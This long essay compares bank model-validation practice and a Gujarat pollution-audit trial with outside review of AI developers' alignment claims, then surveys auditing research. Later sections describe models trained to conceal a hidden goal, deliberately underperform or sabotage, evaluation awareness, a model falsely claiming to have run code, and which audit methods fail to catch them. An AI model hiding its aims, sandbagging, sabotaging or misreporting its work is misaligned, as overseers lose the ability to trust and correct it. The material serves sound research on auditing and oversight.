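# What effective challenge of an AI developer's alignment claims would require

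## What banks mean by effective challenge

In American bank supervision, effective challenge means critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can find its flaws and get them corrected. Banks rely on models to estimate such things as how likely a borrower is to default, what a bond is worth, or how much a trading desk could lose in a day. The people who build a model tend to believe in it, and the people who use it may profit from its estimates, so supervisors expect someone else to look for its flaws as well.

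Companies that develop artificial intelligence now make comparable judgements about their own products. An AI model is misaligned if it pursues harmful aims of its own, and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish assessments of whether their models do this and how much damage could result. Each company stands to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the answer. Bank supervisors faced a version of this problem years ago and listed what a critic needs to be useful. Their list applies only partly to AI, and it assumes critics have something that outside critics of AI companies often lack.

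### The 2011 guidance

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued joint guidance on models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The letter makes effective challenge a guiding principle for managing "model risk", the harm that follows when people act on wrong or misused model outputs. According to the 21-page attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

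The agencies relied mostly on independence and pay to give validators (the staff who check models) the right incentives. Validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. Banks should tie validators' pay and performance reviews to how well, critically and impartially they check models. The agencies were wary of relying on a model's users as critics, because users seldom question a result that works in their favour and may conclude that a model is safe simply because its answers look good for the bank. The agencies did allow developers to do some of the validation themselves, provided an independent party reviewed that work critically and ran further checks.

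Competence meant both modelling skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Validation has three parts. Validators first examine the model's design, including its theory, assumptions and choice of data, and test how much the output changes when they change an input slightly. They then monitor the model in use to check that nobody has altered the code without permission and that market conditions still match the model's assumptions. Finally, in outcomes analysis, they compare the model's forecasts with what happened. The agencies noted that the developer is an important source of information throughout, but cannot be the only one.

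The Federal Reserve and OCC were most concrete about influence. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings upward, and the person they report to should have enough stature to get problems fixed promptly. Staff in charge of risk controls should have the power to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should bar the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until they are resolved. The agencies also suggested that an outsider could judge validators' influence by looking for "a pattern of actual instances" in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of their work. A title or reporting line can also suggest influence, but is much easier to fake than a record of such changes.

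Other regulators used the phrase more loosely. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, treated effective challenge as a property of a firm's whole culture. The consultation draft of its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013) has supervisors look for signs that staff can dissent in practice, and that the chief risk officer ranks level with the heads of business lines and has, and uses, direct access to the firm's board. The draft also cites the "London whale" as a recent failure of culture.

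### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

The whale was a trader in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The nickname came from the size of the office's position in credit derivatives. The bank tracked the risk of such positions by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. In mid-January 2012, the CIO's trades pushed the entire bank over its VaR limit. The CIO was already preparing a new VaR model, which gave a lower figure for the same positions.

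The bank's own task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations both investigated what happened next, and reported in January and March 2013 respectively. The task force found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The bank's Model Review Group, which sat outside the CIO, noticed that staff were computing the figures by hand in spreadsheets and called the process error-prone. It still approved the model on 30 January 2012, with an action plan under which the CIO would automate the calculation. The CIO did not finish the automation, and neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk managers followed up.

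Under the new model, the CIO's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee. At least some of that fall was spurious. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that one spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which lowered the VaR. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct formula gives 10/105, or 9.5%, but the faulty one gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved every measured rate change, and so halved the volatility used to calculate VaR. Traders kept adding to the position. The bank dropped the model in May, and the losses eventually passed $6 billion.

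The spreadsheet did not create the losing trades, but it did suppress a warning. Influence was the condition that failed most plainly. Competent reviewers outside the business line had found the weak point and put it in writing, but nobody was required to act on their finding. In guidance issued nine months earlier, regulators had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk and had told banks not to use a deficient model freely before fixing it. Independence was also weak one level down, since some of the CIO's risk managers told the task force that they did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices.

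### What the 2026 revision kept and cut

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps nearly the same definition of effective challenge. Objective experts assess a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes, which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. The new guidance omits most of SR 11-7's instructions for achieving this.

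| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Those with $1 billion or more in assets, by Orrick's account | Those with over $30 billion |
| Validators' pay | Tied to the quality of their checking | No provision |
| Validators' authority | Explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings upward | "Organizational standing and influence", with no detail |
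| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Ignoring the guidance | Contrary to supervisory expectations | Draws no supervisory criticism by itself |

The last row matters most for anyone who hopes to borrow the idea. The new text has no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Under a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, reports industry complaints that examiners applied the old guidance more prescriptively than its drafters intended, especially at small community banks.

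The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, saying that both are new and changing fast. They also announced a request for information on how banks use them. The exclusion concerns AI tools inside banks, and neither text gave bank supervisors authority over what an AI developer claims about its own model. Still, it is a little awkward that the regulators with the most developed account of effective challenge have for now declined to apply it to the kind of system AI developers make claims about.

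### Does it matter where the critic sits?

In the new guidance, the Federal Reserve and its partners wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick reads this as a notable shift away from independence.

There is a decent case for putting less weight on organisational separation. The 2011 text already said that independence is "not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. A bank can put its validators in a separate building under a separate executive and still get timid or ignorant reviews from them. Separation also has a drawback, because the people furthest from a model usually know it least. JPMorgan's reviewers sat outside the Chief Investment Office, yet they approved a model whose main operational weakness they had themselves described.

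Rigour is harder to check from outside than structure. A supervisor can find out in an afternoon who sets a validator's bonus, but would have to repeat the review to learn whether that validator quietly dropped a line of questioning. Incentives also affect which questions a reviewer asks as much as the answers, so a reviewer who depends on the business line can do careful, technically correct work on everything except the issue that would get the model rejected. The agencies seem to partly accept this, since the same 2026 text lists misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a potential conflict of interest.

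How much a reviewer's place in the organization matters depends largely on whether anyone learns later who was right. If a model's forecasts are checked against outcomes every day, the results will expose a lax review, and supervisors can worry less about reporting lines. Without that check, the critic's position and pay are among the few things an outsider can verify in advance. The JPMorgan case fits neither side neatly. Moving the reviewers further from the CIO would not have helped, but giving them the power to withhold approval until the automation was complete, and making them use it, probably would have.

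### Alignment claims

An alignment claim is a developer's statement that a model does not pursue harmful aims of its own, or that the risk of this is low. Anthropic made one in October 2025, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly Claude Opus 4. It judged that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the models contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has since begun regularly writing such risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how much catastrophic risk its models pose.

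The word "model" refers to different things in banking and AI. In the banking case, the model was the VaR calculation, which measured a portfolio. In the AI case, the model is what is being measured, and the developer's assessment of it corresponds to the VaR calculation. Effective challenge of an alignment claim therefore starts with the assessment, checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters. A challenge may lead to changes in the AI model, much as a corrected VaR figure might have led JPMorgan to cut its position, but it can succeed without them, for instance by getting the developer to withdraw an overconfident conclusion.

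Assessments of this kind would have fallen outside SR 11-7 even in 2011, because the guidance covered methods whose output is a number. In a footnote, regulators asked banks to put their more qualitative methods through a rigorous control process too, but didn't describe one. An alignment claim is mostly qualitative. It can rest on evidence about the model's aims, evidence that the model can't do great harm, or safeguards that would catch it if it tried, and the developer usually combines these by judgement.

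### Where the analogy is weak

The biggest difference is in outcomes analysis, and VaR is close to an ideal case for it. If VaR is set so that losses should exceed it on 5% of days, they should do so on about 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. If an error halves the reported VaR and daily results follow a normal curve, losses will exceed the halved figure on about 20% of days, or some 51 times in the year. Even in two months, the expected count is eight instead of two. Comparing actual losses with the reported VaR, which bankers call back-testing, would usually expose the mistake within a quarter, regardless of how good the reviewers were.

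Nothing similar exists for a claim that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe. One obstacle is that the failures in question are rare. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model attempts serious sabotage in fewer than one task in a million. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%, which takes roughly 3/*p* clean tests, or three million in this example. The tests would also have to resemble the work the model does after release, and a developer cannot stage the worst cases for real.

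Concealment is harder to deal with than rarity, because more testing does not solve it. Unlike a bank's portfolio, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of it. The three million clean results would then show only how the model behaves under observation. So no run of good results quite establishes an alignment claim, though a single bad one can refute it. A challenger will often be able to report only that the developer's evidence does not support its conclusion, which a developer can dismiss more easily than a demonstrated fault.

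The Federal Reserve and OCC justified validation partly on the grounds that the bank as a whole bears the risk of a bad model. JPMorgan's shareholders, for example, lost the $6 billion. A bank's leaders therefore have a selfish reason to want honest critics, even when a trading desk does not. An AI developer would also suffer from a disaster, but people outside the company would bear most of the harm, so its self-interest gives it less reason to pay for unwelcome criticism than the public has.

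The banking rules are still useful despite these differences. The agencies knew that back-testing sometimes fails because data are lacking or a forecast runs many years ahead. In such cases they asked banks to pay more attention to a model's limitations, tell senior management plainly about them, and use other controls to limit the damage. They also recommended early-warning measures that begin soon after a model goes into use, and cautioned that agreement between a model and a benchmark can give false comfort. This advice suits alignment claims rather well. The 2026 agencies' relaxed approach to organizational structure does not transfer, because who the reviewer answers to matters a great deal when later events will not reveal a lax review, or will reveal it only through a disaster.

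### Why access has to be added

The three supports for effective challenge in the 2011 guidance do not include access to what is being challenged. Access hardly needed listing, because the guidance was written with validators employed by the bank in mind, and it tells model owners elsewhere to provide all the information that validation requires. JPMorgan's reviewers could look at the spreadsheet process, and their problem began after they had seen it.

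The guidance does address limited access in one case, when a bank buys a model from a vendor, who may keep the code and method secret. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks in this position to rely more on testing the model from outside, by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models. But a bank, as a customer, can demand test results and an account of the model's limitations before it buys, and can decline to buy.

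An outside evaluator of an AI model is in that bank's position but lacks its bargaining power. Unless a law provides otherwise, the evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. Developers have reasons to withhold information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists model weights first among the things an owner may want to keep from an evaluator or the public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer can train on them. This can lead to a deadlock, because each side needs information that the other wants to protect.

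Access is better treated separately from competence, even though a critic cannot judge evidence without seeing it, because the two problems have different remedies. An evaluator can hire better people or develop better methods on its own, but only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can give it access to the records.

### Four conditions and four outcomes

A challenger is any person or body, inside or outside the company, that tests or disputes an alignment claim. The test for a challenger, adapted to AI, has four conditions.

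- Independence: the challenger does not lose money, work or standing by reporting an unwelcome finding. This takes over what the 2011 guidance called incentives, and it includes the matter of who pays an outside evaluator.
- Competence: the challenger has the skill, methods and time to tell a sound claim from an unsound one. Time belongs here because an expert with three days may have to leave out the tests that count.
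- Access: what the challenger may see and use. It runs from public documents, through ordinary use of the finished model, to the weights, the training data and the company's internal records.
- Influence: the authority or standing to have a finding acted on, including the power to delay or stop a release.

The conditions are hard to meet at the same time. A company's own safety staff may see almost everything, but they depend on the company for their salaries. A university researcher may be free to publish anything but have access only to the public product.

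Meeting the conditions is still only a promise of effectiveness. Following the 2011 idea that influence shows itself in actual instances of change, the other half of the test is what happened after the challenger spoke up. There are four possible results, from weakest to strongest:

1. No documented response.
2. The developer reworded the claim.
3. The developer changed the model or a safeguard.
4. The developer delayed, restricted or stopped the release, or someone else made it do so.

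The first result on the scale means only that no record of a response exists, not that nothing happened, because companies fix things without announcing it. A higher result isn't always better, since a good challenger should leave a sound claim standing. A reviewer who blocked every release would score high but be useless. A single "no change" therefore proves little, but a long series of them, across many challengers and models, would be hard to explain by the developers always having been right. Timing also matters. JPMorgan eventually abandoned its VaR model, but only after the losses had begun to mount. Its reviewers' warning about the spreadsheets could have mattered in January, but it belongs at the bottom of the scale.

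## An experiment with auditors' pay in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that independence changes what a critic reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in which some plants no longer chose or paid their pollution auditors, while others still did both. The researchers could also send a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements and count the false ones, which is seldom possible with an alignment claim.

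### The audit market before the trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Before the reform, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, required its staff to have technical degrees, and allowed the regulator to disqualify it for false reports.

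Nobody involved had a high opinion of the audit results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in their sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements for the lower price.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Working with the regulator, the researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts.

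- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a fund raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
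- Pay for accuracy: in the second year only, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for suspended particles in smoke, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

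Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of compliant readings by 29 percentage points, judging by the re-checks. Under the new system, they overstated it by about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, which had not hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the new system.

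Plants under the new system also polluted less, though the evidence for this is weaker. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the overall reduction at 28%.

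The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was just over the limit. More truthful reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them, so the trial is evidence about the influence of auditors' reports as well as auditors' independence.

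### What the trial cannot separate

Each plant got the whole package or none of it, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. A central fund would not help much if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and re-checks are a weak deterrent when auditors win business by being known as lenient.

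The trial gives some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison. The trial provides no evidence that the central fund, which is usually the focus of AI proposals, works alone. It also lasted just two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors.

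The regulator adopted much of the package anyway. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019), which helped to fund the trial, reports that the regulator approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and put them into effect in January 2015. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can no longer negotiate the fee or choose their auditor.

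### How AI evaluators are chosen and paid

Developers run most of the evaluations they cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, published in 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and they count a minor test the same as a decisive one.

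Concentrated funding matters even when the money has nothing to do with a developer. Epoch AI's *Our funding* reports that the research nonprofit received $22.7 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. A donor like that has no product to protect, but it can have firm views about which risks deserve attention, and an evaluator that depends on it may be slow to disagree.

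Developers usually also decide who evaluates them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank could try another agency if the first refused it a top rating. Gujarat's old system is an even closer match, because the party being audited picked the auditor. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results. Milder failings are more likely, such as a softer summary or an easier set of tests.

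METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, deals with the problem by refusing developers' money. It is funded mainly by donations, and it rejects any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free access to models and "significant free tokens", in effect computing credits, for its evaluations and other research. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, acknowledged that free access also creates a conflicting incentive.

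METR's record suggests how much that access matters. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and 12 were partnerships with developers. The three done without company involvement were of Chinese models by DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. If a developer disliked a report and withdrew access, METR would keep its donations but lose the work, so it only partly meets the independence condition.

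Other evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally charges clients a fair market price. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and recuses staff with a financial interest in them, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators have also proposed common minimum conditions on model access, contingent pay and recusal. Rules like these prevent a developer from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator may still worry about losing next year's contract. One advantage of paid work over charity is that it can grow with demand.

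Government testers have no contract to lose, since taxpayers pay their salaries. But they may still need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model, and a government that wants AI investment has its own reasons to be tactful with developers. Kalkar and colleagues also mention political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as hazards for government-run bodies. Governments can instead pay others to do the testing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes government-led development of tests from work with contractors, grants to third parties, and development by AI companies. METR already combines several sources, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

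### Proposals for a common fund

Two recent proposals would bring AI assessment closer to the Gujarat model. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Gujarat's old rules also required rotation, with little success.

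Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make payment compulsory. Evaluators would submit plans and bids to a fund administrator. The administrator would assign the work under published rules and pay at agreed milestones, without seeing the findings. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. They work at evaluation organizations that might one day draw on such a fund, a possible conflict of interest that does not make the design a bad one.

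Their precedents are less close than they look. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of listed American companies, is funded by compulsory fees, but the companies still hire their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where the audited party didn't hire the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent, because it can appoint a reviewer and make the firm pay. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content on the company's platforms, is funded through an irrevocable trust but relies on Meta to top up the trust.

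Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest developers. Koivula and Tlaie estimate the levy at $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels, about what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. In Gujarat, the reform cost around $1,300 per plant, compared with a tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits. No comparable estimate of benefits exists for AI, and the levy excludes the staff time and delay that a serious evaluation imposes. Smaller firms would also need lower fees.

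The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all trained to take the same standard measurements, and more of them wanted to take part than the trial could use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a much younger field, with specialised organisations only in the United States and Britain. These organisations are not interchangeable, because Apollo Research concentrates on deception, Transluce on examining models' internals, and SecureBio on biological risks. Choosing at random between one or two qualified candidates would change little. Developers also compete for the same people, and Barnes wrote that the soaring pay developers offer constrains METR's hiring. A fund could help by paying for training and new entrants, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, but that takes years.

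The fund could also be captured. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and supply the first money, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies and evaluators from the fund's governance. The stricter rule seems wiser when so few companies would supply most of the money. Even under that rule, a single fund concentrates the risk, because every evaluator would be affected if developers, or people with one fixed idea of which risks count, gained influence over the administrator. Today an evaluator who falls out with one donor can approach another.

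### Which parts of the reform AI has

| Part of the Gujarat trial | METR | Apollo Research | Government testers | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the evaluator | No | No | No, though governments can choose what to test | Yes, after competitive bids |
| The money is outside the developer's control | Yes, apart from free access and credits | No | Yes | Yes, through compulsory fees |
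| Someone re-checks a random sample | No regular scheme | No regular scheme | No regular scheme | Yes, by an oversight body |
| Accuracy raises pay | No | No | No | Not directly, but good work helps to win assignments |

METR and the government testers have come closest to effective challenge, but they have only one of its four parts. Neither has the feature that stopped plants in Gujarat from seeking out lenient auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI's plan to place evaluators inside AI companies, announced in September 2026, improves access but still lets the developer choose the evaluator.

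Re-checks look like the easiest part to add now. A second team could repeat a random sample of another evaluator's tests on the same model version, if the developer kept that version available. This would expose careless or invented results, but not a blind spot that both teams share. Evaluation awareness could also mislead both teams.

Paying for accuracy is harder, because the Gujarat formula compared each auditor's reading with a trustworthy measurement, and no such measurement exists for a model's aims. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which ones are simulated. For an alignment claim, the organisers would give evaluators a model with a planted flaw and see whether they find it.

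## An experiment in auditing a model with a hidden goal

Researchers at Anthropic have already tested auditors on a model with a planted flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed the auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a particular problem and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the problem, so they can score the auditors, much as the re-checks in Gujarat let Duflo and colleagues score theirs.

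### How the model learned to hide its goal

Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models wherever it could, whether or not the user benefited, and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, as a substitute for human judgement, and the developer trains the main model towards answers that score well. If the reward model scores recipes higher when they contain chocolate, the main model may learn to put chocolate in every recipe.

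In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They followed the same three stages but used simpler methods in places.

1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, so that it knew what the biases were.
2. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one exploiting more biases than the other, and trained the model to prefer the more biased one.
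3. They had Claude, Anthropic's own model, interrogate it, and trained it to prefer answers that kept the goal secret.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage. The model learned to exploit those too, which suggests that it had picked up a general aim and not just a list of habits. Before the third stage, it sometimes explained when questioned that its out-of-place film recommendations came from biases in reward models. Afterwards it almost never revealed its goal, even when the questioner already knew it.

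### Four teams and three kinds of evidence

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the goal. An auditor can look for such a goal in what the model says, in its internal activity, or in its training data. Later work on the same game and its public copy suggests how useful each kind of evidence is.

The model's own statements are the least dependable evidence. Marks and colleagues got some information the model otherwise concealed by having it write as someone other than the assistant. Something about reward-model biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about the assistant. Both methods failed almost completely on the public copy of the model.

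Examining internal activity was more promising. The replicators used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity inside a model into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when the copy exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote, and also on the first-stage documents about biases. The replicators did not run a game of their own, and said they were unsure whether the feature would have led an audit team to the goal.

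An auditor who can search the training data may come across the documents that describe the biases. This is partly an artefact of the experiment, because the researchers planted the goal by putting those documents in the training data. If a goal emerged by accident, the data would probably contain no such explanation of it.

The case for giving auditors weights and training data is that they can study both without the model's cooperation. But four teams are too few to measure how much that access helps. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate. Teams also differ in skill, so the one failure may have little to do with access. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that people cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful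 result is nearly impossible.

No release depended on what the teams found, so the game tested competence and access but not independence or influence. Anthropic later drew on methods developed for the game when auditing its own products.

### Replacing the teams with AI agents

Researchers can have an AI agent repeat the same audit many times, starting afresh each time. Anthropic had an agent play the original auditing game, with tools for chatting to the model, reading its internal activity and searching its training data. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early guess, but pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the goal. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed it on the same game it used as the test.

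AuditBench widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten candidate behaviours at the end of a run, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

Even by that generous standard, the agent succeeded in just 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse than this tool, and one did worse than chat alone.

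How researchers planted and hid the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from example conversations and received the tougher training. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

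The agent often had the clue and missed it, so this result doesn't show that access to a model's internals is overrated. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The interpretability tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent lacked the skill to use the clue, and a stronger agent might do better.

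Wide access doesn't guarantee success for stronger auditors either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The opposing team could examine the models' internals and train them further, but still could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

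An easier test produced the most encouraging result of 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to evade an audit. They mixed these with two benign versions. A human auditor working with an AI agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would sort all five correctly once in 32 tries on average.

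Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its roughly 2,100 test conversations included plain sabotage by the other two, but these examples were hard to notice in the overall summary and average scores, which also covered many lesser oddities. The human auditor, Bowman, found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Bowman is a co-author who does similar work on Anthropic's real releases, so the result is evidence about the competence of the company's audits but not about their independence.

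Two newer methods require more access than the ability to chat with the model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a second model, the "student", on a suspect model's answers to ordinary questions. The student tended to pick up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it. Given three answers to direct questions, an AI auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for students, compared with 38% for the original models. The students' greater tendency to admit the behaviour largely disappeared when student and suspect came from different base models, so an outside auditor would need the developer to supply an earlier version of the suspect model.

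Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour learned to show it faster than one that didn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one. However, the auditor must first guess roughly what to look for, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

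Nearly all these success rates come from planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 study of how to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, says it is unclear whether the gains from auditing tools carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test models. Kane and colleagues give one natural example. The open model Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Training it to do this openly took far fewer parameters than training it to lash out at users, which it had not been known to do.

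### A challenge from public documents

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. This avoids having to show that the model's aims are good, which is harder. The developer reasons that a misaligned model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging by tests on stand-in tasks, falls short on at least one of them.

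*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months trying to refute DeepMind's argument. Each member first read the argument alone and noted concerns. The team then worked out ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm and checked whether any bypassed DeepMind's two requirements. Two members went through every step of the argument looking for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine it if they held up, and criticised each other's findings. The team also drafted rival arguments and developed the three most promising.

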